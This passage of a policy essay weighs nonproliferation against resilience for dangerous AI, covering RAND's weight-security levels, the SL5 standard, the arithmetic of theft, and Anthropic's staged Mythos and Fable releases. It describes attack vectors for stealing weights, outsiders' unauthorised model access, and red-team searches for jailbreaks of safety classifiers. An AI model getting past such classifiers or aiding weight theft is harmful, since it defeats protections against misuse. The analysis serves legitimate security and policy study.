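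Toner's argument starts with two trends in cost. The best model costs more to train each year, but once some model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching that level again falls quickly. She separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target deals with whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and it can work by watching the few companies that can afford to train them. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to control a particular ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. That ability stays just as dangerous while more and more people become able to afford it. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a group that wants smallpox needs only a model good enough to help make it.

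Toner thinks chip controls can limit how many companies have the hundreds of thousands of leading chips that a frontier model may require, but that they are useless for preventing someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner illustrates the problem by imagining a world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, so the premise that new material is hard to make still holds for terrorists, but Toner expects it to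 fail for AI.

One reply is that defenders can always use a better model than attackers have, for instance this year's model to find the flaws that last year's could exploit. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but somebody still has to install the fix. Another reply is that even if training gets cheaper, somebody has to train and publish a model before a terrorist can have it. As long as only a few developers can do this, their governments could agree not to let them. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan notes that laboratories in the two countries make the vast majority of the top models, and that both governments want to prevent such attacks. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, is less hopeful, because computers and biology laboratories are not housed in the large, distinctive sites that make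 nuclear arms control easier. He points out that states have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a precedent.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead using the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available, which she calls the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when attackers can get models that can do it. During this period, governments and companies can teach power grid operators about the attacks to expect, build the newest models into defensive software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection. Toner says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as examples of the scale of work required.

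She supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. The first is a limited delay in the spread of new abilities. Companies already keep their most advanced models private, and open equivalents arrive months or years later, a delay she considers valuable. The second is to detect the danger sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. She judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do so.

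The value of a delay is easiest to see in a simple sum. If work on a defence begins as soon as the buffer opens, then

period of exposure = time to build the defence − length of the buffer

Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, and an open-weight model with the dangerous ability appears nine months after work begins. Society is exposed for 15 months. Delaying the model by six months reduces the exposure to nine months, and foreseeing the ability early enough to start work six months sooner reduces it to three. But if nobody starts on the defence until the model is public, the exposure lasts 24 months however long the delay was. The delay would still have some value, because it would postpone the danger.

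Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she thinks society's chances are poor. Even a single threat could arrive before defences are ready if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators are very slow to change. An advocate of strict control could take this as a reason to restrict access for longer. Toner's answer is that a good plan can fail and still be better than the alternative. This is persuasive if strict control would fail, but weaker where control could hold for several more years, because a vaccine programme may need that time.

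### One chokepoint

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. The two Princeton computer scientists are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", which society can handle much as it handled electricity or the internet. If a technical advance suddenly makes capable models cheap to train, they say, controls on access could fail, and the damage will be greater if governments have neglected other defences. Resilience, their word for society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, depends on many separate defences, so a failure in one, such as a hospital not patching its computers, does not disable another, such as DNA screening.

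Hendrycks and colleagues propose three sets of controls, but all three work by limiting access to the model. Once a developer outside the regime publishes a capable model, only the controls on chips can still limit its use, and they do little to stop anyone from running a model small enough for ordinary hardware.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other worry is about state power. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was feasible because every bomb needs fissile material. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. To hold a dangerous ability back for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps the use of hosted ones, and they ask whether it would go on to control the movement of researchers. They describe an intervention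 as more "extraordinary" the more it

- acts on predicted harm before anyone has demonstrated the harm,
- restricts people who are not responsible for it, and
- goes around normal lawmaking, for example by emergency order.

They want a stronger justification for each feature that is present. Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once controlled the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations undid the controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption mostly protects people, so Hendrycks and colleagues' own test would have let it spread. It is a weaker precedent for a model that can design a pathogen.

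Their proposal is also less authoritarian than the nuclear comparison suggests. They would license chip sales but not AI developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. For developers, they rely on liability instead. Resilience can burden innocent people too. A law that makes DNA companies check every customer applies before any harm occurs and falls on firms that have done nothing wrong, so it has two of the three features of an extraordinary intervention. But it affects only one industry and a narrow set of products, whereas a ban on a general model withholds everything else the model can do.

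### Whether resilience can come in time

Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on the history of computer security. The internet brought self-spreading programs that did billions of dollars of damage, and nobody responded by restricting computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and patched it faster. Some of the testing tools were already far better than any human at finding flaws. Criminals could use them for free too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect patches to lag in largely the same places, so the two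 accounts of software differ less than their conclusions do.

A few bad years are tolerable when the damage is a website going offline, but they may not be when it is a pandemic, because compensation and recovery do nothing for the people who have died. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and that governments can act on all of these now. Their case in biology therefore depends on those obstacles staying in place as models improve, while Amodei, who fears an attack with widely available materials, assumes that they won't.

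Governments have done little of this work so far. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record underwhelming and attribute it to the number of people who have to act. Resilience needs money from legislators, cooperation between agencies, and changes at thousands of hospitals and utilities, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million for 2027 from the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes resilience efforts worldwide as "uneven and largely untested". Money also cannot fully solve the difficulty, mentioned in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), of preparing for kinds of incident that nobody has foreseen.

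### A technology without a civilian grade

Other critics think the nuclear model fails because peaceful and harmful uses of AI can't be separated in the same way. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can generate nuclear power without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so an agreement can allow power generation and forbid the other two. The United States has such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no equivalent dividing line, because the same model serves both peaceful and harmful uses.

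Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. The most advanced chips come closest to this, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up in time. They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian warns that broad restrictions could widen the gap between rich and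 developing countries.

The line between civil and military nuclear material was less clear than this suggests, and converting civilian research reactors to safer uranium made it clearer. The equivalent in AI would be to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues also limit their proposed ban on open weights to models above a threshold of skill in virology, and vetted scientists could still use hosted models.

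Even so, the objection still largely holds. As general models improve, the best open-weight ones may all cross that threshold, and the ban would then cover the models that businesses and researchers most want to download. Unless filtering works well, the ban would be poorly targeted in Anderljung and Hazell's sense.

The critics' proposals are hard to apply to terrorists. Klyman and Piliero recommend risk assessments by companies and agreements about how states behave, such as the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, but terrorists would not join such agreements. Pan and Cheng (2025), writing as nonproliferation specialists in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, accept that nuclear-style safeguards are no longer enough when a capable model can run on local hardware. They suggest a tax that rises with a model's potential to help someone make weapons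 of mass destruction, with the revenue going to monitoring and enforcement. The tax would encourage developers to add safeguards or keep their most dangerous models private, so it is partly a way to use price to control access at the source. Pan and Cheng would also impose tariffs on countries that refuse to take part and export controls on companies that do too little.

### Delay and defence together

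Most of the critics accept restricting access to gain a short delay. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting advanced models might help in the short run, and they consider US export controls on chips a modest measure. The Stimson Center thinks a temporary restriction may have been right for Anthropic's model Mythos, although it expects an open equivalent within about a year. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls provide a limited time, and that the policy question is how to use it.

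Toner reports that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare, though she thinks Hendrycks and colleagues do mean to deny access indefinitely. Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category and calls those without dangerous abilities a public good. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for open release, and says these need to reinforce one another.

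They still disagree about whether restricting models makes governments neglect other defences. The Stimson Center says restriction takes money and political attention away from patching and better infrastructure. The proposed budget cut is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, since a government can cut its cyber agency for reasons unrelated to AI models. Restriction can also be part of the defence if defenders get the model first and use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an equivalent model becomes public.

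Testing before release has support on both sides as well. Amodei wants it mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks even China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks. Kapoor and Narayanan are comfortable with voluntary tests that give defenders more time. It is harder to decide what should happen when an open-weight model fails. If the government can block its release indefinitely, the government has the power Kapoor and Narayanan fear. If it cannot, defenders get a warning and as much time as the developer is willing to wait.

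## Protecting weights from theft: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Limits on who may use a hosted model work only while its weights stay private, so the developer also has to stop anyone from copying them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study based on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, set out what this would take. RAND concentrated on the weights because one file holds most of what a thief would want. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that anyone with the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. The weights also seemed easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because most employees can work without being able to copy the file.

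### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods a thief could use to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, defeating the system that checks them, and going around that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. The remaining four categories are eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people.

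Any one of these methods can be enough to steal the weights, so better software does not make up for an engineer who takes a bribe. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for state agencies, and a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

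| Level | Whom it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary cloud security, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Use of the weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
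| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that shield the weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

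RAND defines even SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but not on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a determined superpower. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

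### A building with a narrow exit

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies. The task force wants these companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The standard's first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

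Under the standard, a company keeps its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single site, is cut off from the internet and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. It sits inside a larger network, also cut off from the internet, where researchers work and can send requests to the model. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, double doors stop people from slipping in behind a colleague, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

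Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. This works even if nobody notices the thief, provided the weights are much larger than the answers researchers need to take out. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Over a 10-gigabit link, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the hardware lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take 116 days, or 29 days if the thief compresses the file to a quarter of its size. The limit would still let out about 17,000 words of text a second, which may be enough for a research team but not for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

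The standard forbids outside connections, so a company could not run a public service from this network. The standard is meant for models that a company trains and uses internally, especially those that can automate AI research. RAND also thought more research was needed before public services could meet SL5, and Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, left open whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for users. A developer whose model would be very dangerous if stolen may therefore have to choose between selling access to it and giving it the strongest protection.

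Some of the requirements can't be met today. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not design their chips to resist physical attacks. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can fully secure a long-distance link between two sites against a state. If such links can't be secured, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

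### Ideas that fit in a sentence

Limiting outgoing data does little to protect an idea that an engineer can simply tell someone. Two years after its report on weights, RAND published a companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which it calls algorithmic insights. The study lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the earlier report, but six are new, including drawing a researcher out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former employees.

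These insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a company cannot lock them in one place. Valuable insights can be short. At RAND's workshop, experts said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. In early 2023 hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

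Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that no employee knows all of it. At the highest level, nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, remote work on the protected ideas would end, and some staff might live on site. This would slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Thiergart thinks that the separation common in US intelligence work would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

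When the concern is misuse of a finished model, losing the weights is usually more urgent than losing know-how. Someone who steals the weights has a working model immediately, whereas a new training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A terrorist group would therefore have much more use for the weights than for the method. But some techniques for improving a model after its initial training are cheap enough for a small team to apply to an open-weight model.

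Leaked know-how also makes it easier to build a new model without stealing one. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, and leaks spread such methods to other developers. Those developers could therefore match a model's capabilities even if its weights were never stolen.

### What companies protect against now

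Companies do not publish their RAND level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were well behind. The published policies of two of them are roughly consistent with this. Also in May 2025, Anthropic introduced measures to protect the weights of its most capable model from non-state attackers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later company report, says the measures are aimed at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They include limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown methods of attack, and Anthropic says that no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers.

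Google DeepMind updated its policy in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the policy, it set a standard called Security Level 2+ for models with dangerous potential for misuse. The standard adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, and covers much the same attackers as SL3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends a higher level, SL4, for the whole industry and wants companies to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

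Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder, for reasons that ai.rud.is summarises. Developers keep adding data centres, some with weaker security than others, and AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies are improving their defences. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive, compared with using hosted models, as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

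Few losses of weights are publicly known. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of the company's models. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as the permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases the developer had already given the file to outsiders, so stronger defences around its own servers would not have prevented the leak.

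No leading developer appears to have confirmed that hackers stole the weights of a hosted model, but this is only weak evidence that it has not happened. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The original stays in the store

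Stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and that nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

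Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory like those at the Soviet stores would not reveal the theft. The developer has to detect the copying itself from access logs or unusual amounts of outgoing data. Otherwise, it may not learn of the theft until someone publishes the weights or uses them in a way that investigators can trace, and by then there may be copies that nobody can recover.

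In other ways weights are easier to guard than uranium. Bomb material is easy to hide, whereas terabytes of data must leave through a known network connection or on a physical disk. The developer also owns the connection and can limit its capacity, which no government can do to a long land border. RAND's experts disagreed about how well such limits work in practice and how much they hinder legitimate use. But Bunn's point about "the certainty of location" applies to both weights and uranium, at least until the first successful theft.

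### How copying changes the arithmetic

With uranium, halving the chance that a theft succeeds halves the expected number of successes, because every theft yields its own limited amount. Weights are different if the thief publishes them. The first theft supplies everyone, and later ones add nothing. Let n again be the number of attempts and a the chance that any one of them succeeds. Let m be the number of people who would each try one misuse with the stolen model, and s the share of those misuses that get past downstream defences such as DNA screening. Then

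chance that the weights escape = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

expected successful misuses = [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] × m × s

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten attempts to steal the weights, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that the weights escape is 65%. If 100 people then misuse them and a fifth of the misuses get past the downstream defences, the expected number of successful misuses is 13. Halving the share that gets past those defences, to a tenth, reduces this number to 6.5. Halving each attempt's chance of success, to 5%, reduces it only to 8, because the chance of escape is still 40%. To halve the expected number through security alone, the developer would have to cut each attempt's chance of success to about 3.9%.

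The benefit of halving a depends on how good security already is:

| Chance that one theft succeeds | Chance that the weights escape | Successful misuses | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, cut to 25% | 99.9%, falling to 94.4% | 20.0, falling to 18.9 | 6% |
| 10%, cut to 5% | 65%, falling to 40% | 13.0, falling to 8.0 | 38% |
| 1%, cut to 0.5% | 9.6%, falling to 4.9% | 1.9, falling to 1.0 | 49% |

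When security is poor, a thief who fails once will probably succeed on another attempt, so a moderate improvement achieves little. If a thief makes ten attempts, cutting the chance that each one succeeds from 50% to 40% lowers the chance that the weights escape by only half a percentage point. Cutting it from 11% to 1% lowers the chance of escape from 69% to under 10%. Because one stolen copy is enough, improving security helps most when it is already almost complete, whereas stronger downstream defences reduce the harm by the same proportion however good or bad security is.

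A company with nearly perfect security may still do better to spend its next dollar elsewhere. In the table, going from 10% to 5% prevents five successful misuses, while going from 1% to 0.5% prevents only about one and may well cost more. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a thief may learn from a failure, or a company may notice the attempt and close the gap.

The risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. RAND gives a similar warning about its estimates, which describe a single operation. But the weights are worth protecting only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. If that leaves time for five attempts instead of ten, halving the chance that each attempt succeeds (a) from 10% to 5% reduces the harm by 45% instead of 38%. Moderate security therefore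 reduces harm by a larger share when others will soon match the model.

### Thieves who keep the file

All of this assumes that the thief shares the weights. A state that has spent millions of dollars stealing a model has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would give every rival the same advantage. If several states each make one attempt and keep what they steal, the arithmetic is the same as for uranium. Halving *a* halves the expected number of states with a copy, so even partial security helps proportionally. But a state that keeps trying needs to succeed only once, so moderate security mostly delays it.

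Suppose two criminal groups and eight states each try once to steal a model's weights, and only the criminals would publish them. The developer's defences limit each criminal group to a 1% chance of success, but each state has a 30% chance. There is then a 94% chance that at least one state gets the weights, but only a 2% chance that they become public. A developer that can stop criminals and insiders but not states may therefore still keep its model from terrorists.

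That depends on the states being able to guard what they stole. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. In 2017 WikiLeaks said it had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. If each stolen copy in the example has a 10% chance of leaking from the state that holds it, the chance that the weights become public rises from 2% to 23%. A state might also pass the model to an ally or an armed group it supports.

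A state can do great harm without sharing the weights, for instance by using the model to attack another country's infrastructure. Some downstream defences offer little protection against a state, because a government that wants a pathogen can make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company that screens its customers. This makes a stronger case for SL4 and SL5, but one that concerns conflict between states.

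If the aim is to keep a model away from terrorists, the worst-protected company matters most. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and each faces ten attempts by thieves who would publish the weights. Three of the companies stop 99% of attempts and one stops 90%. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 74%. If the three better-protected companies improve to stopping 99.9% of attempts, that chance falls only to 66%, but if the weakest company improves to 99% instead, it falls to 33%. Bringing every company with such a model up to SL3 would probably do more against terrorism than bringing one of them to SL5, unless another company with an equally capable model publishes its weights.

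## Claude Mythos and Fable: access limited by the developer, then by the government

A developer that keeps its weights private can decide who uses a model, and its government can overrule that decision. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at breaking into software. In June it released a filtered successor to the public, and three days later the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. Nobody is known to have stolen the weights, so the limits on access had a fair chance to work.

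### Defenders first

To break into a computer system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview could do both with little human help. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD. It also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

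According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, these skills came from general improvements in AI rather than special training in hacking, so other developers were likely to reach them soon. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In Toner's terms, the company was trying to create an adaptation buffer and pay defenders to use it.

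Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what the model can do against weakly protected systems than against well-protected ones.

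Some security experts suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and came to different conclusions about the two skills. The review combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead.

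The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview, of which only one described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Other AI tools had already scanned curl's code, so there may have been little left to find. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier goes further than Epoch AI and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

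If Epoch AI is right, attackers could already search for flaws with other models, so limiting access mainly kept them from using a model that was better at writing exploits. Attackers need a working exploit to take advantage of a flaw. Exploits also help defenders by proving that a flaw is real, but defenders can repair the flaw without one.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In a progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had repaired in total. Mozilla had found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser and fixed them all. It had found less than a tenth as many in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

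Anthropic did publish figures for open-source software, where it had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them, and about 1% of the possible serious flaws the model had identified. Anthropic noted that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairing a flaw before it becomes public, and that it had probably missed some unannounced fixes. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

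The backlog remained nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Anthropic listed 26,153 findings of all severities, and about 10% of them had reached a maintainer. The ledger recorded 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two.

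Even the higher figure is only about 84 repairs a month. The ledger listed 2,096 reported findings with no confirmed fix. If 219 of those account for the gap between the two counts, 1,877 remained, and fixing them at the same rate would take about 22 months. That estimate excludes the roughly 23,000 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June.

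Many of the flaws in the backlog are not serious, so it is less alarming than its size suggests. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude judged 91.5% to be of high or critical severity, while the maintainers judged only 51.3% to be. Some of the remaining findings will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates.

Companies that own their code repaired it much faster, because they didn't need to persuade a volunteer to look at a report. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Early access to Mythos was therefore most useful to organisations like Mozilla, with staff who could act on what it found. For much of the open-source world, money for maintainers might have helped more than a better model, but the donations came to $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits for finding more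 flaws.

After developers repair the code, users still have to install the new version, and attackers can learn from a published fix what was wrong with the old one.

### Unauthorised users

In April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord group had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed where the model was online using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training. Bloomberg said that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

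There is no evidence that anyone obtained the weights, despite the word "leaked" in that headline. Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that Anthropic had found no effect on its core systems. This was probably the breach that Anthropic's August risk report describes, in which contractors used the model but never reached the weights, although the two accounts differ on how they got in.

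It is therefore well established that outsiders used the model and that Anthropic could stop them once it knew. It is less certain how they got in and what they did with the model. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that if a random Discord group could get access, China must have it as well. He may be right, but his only evidence was the ease of the first breach.

Lindner's stronger point was that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that each new partner adds more. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 39%. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. With 200 organisations the chance is 87%, though the new partners included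 the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people.

### The same model behind filters

Also on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. It released one for general use a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company's position had changed since April. Anthropic said it had doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. Outsiders had little way to tell whether the safeguards had become strong enough that week or the company had become more willing to accept the risk.

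Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, has no filters on cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

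Anthropic designed the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets past them with a small trick will usually reach only harmless material, and needs a much better trick to reach anything dangerous. How much this inconveniences honest users depends on their work. Most people who use Fable 5 to write or program will rarely notice the classifiers, but at launch a biologist would have got the weaker model for most questions about biology.

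A trick of this kind is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every jailbreak. It aims to make serious ones slow and expensive enough that it can notice them, and it keeps records of all use for 30 days to help it do so.

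This staged release fits Anderljung and Hazell's advice better than the original restriction did. In April almost no one had access to the model, but in June most people could use it for most purposes and needed approval only for the dangerous ones.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

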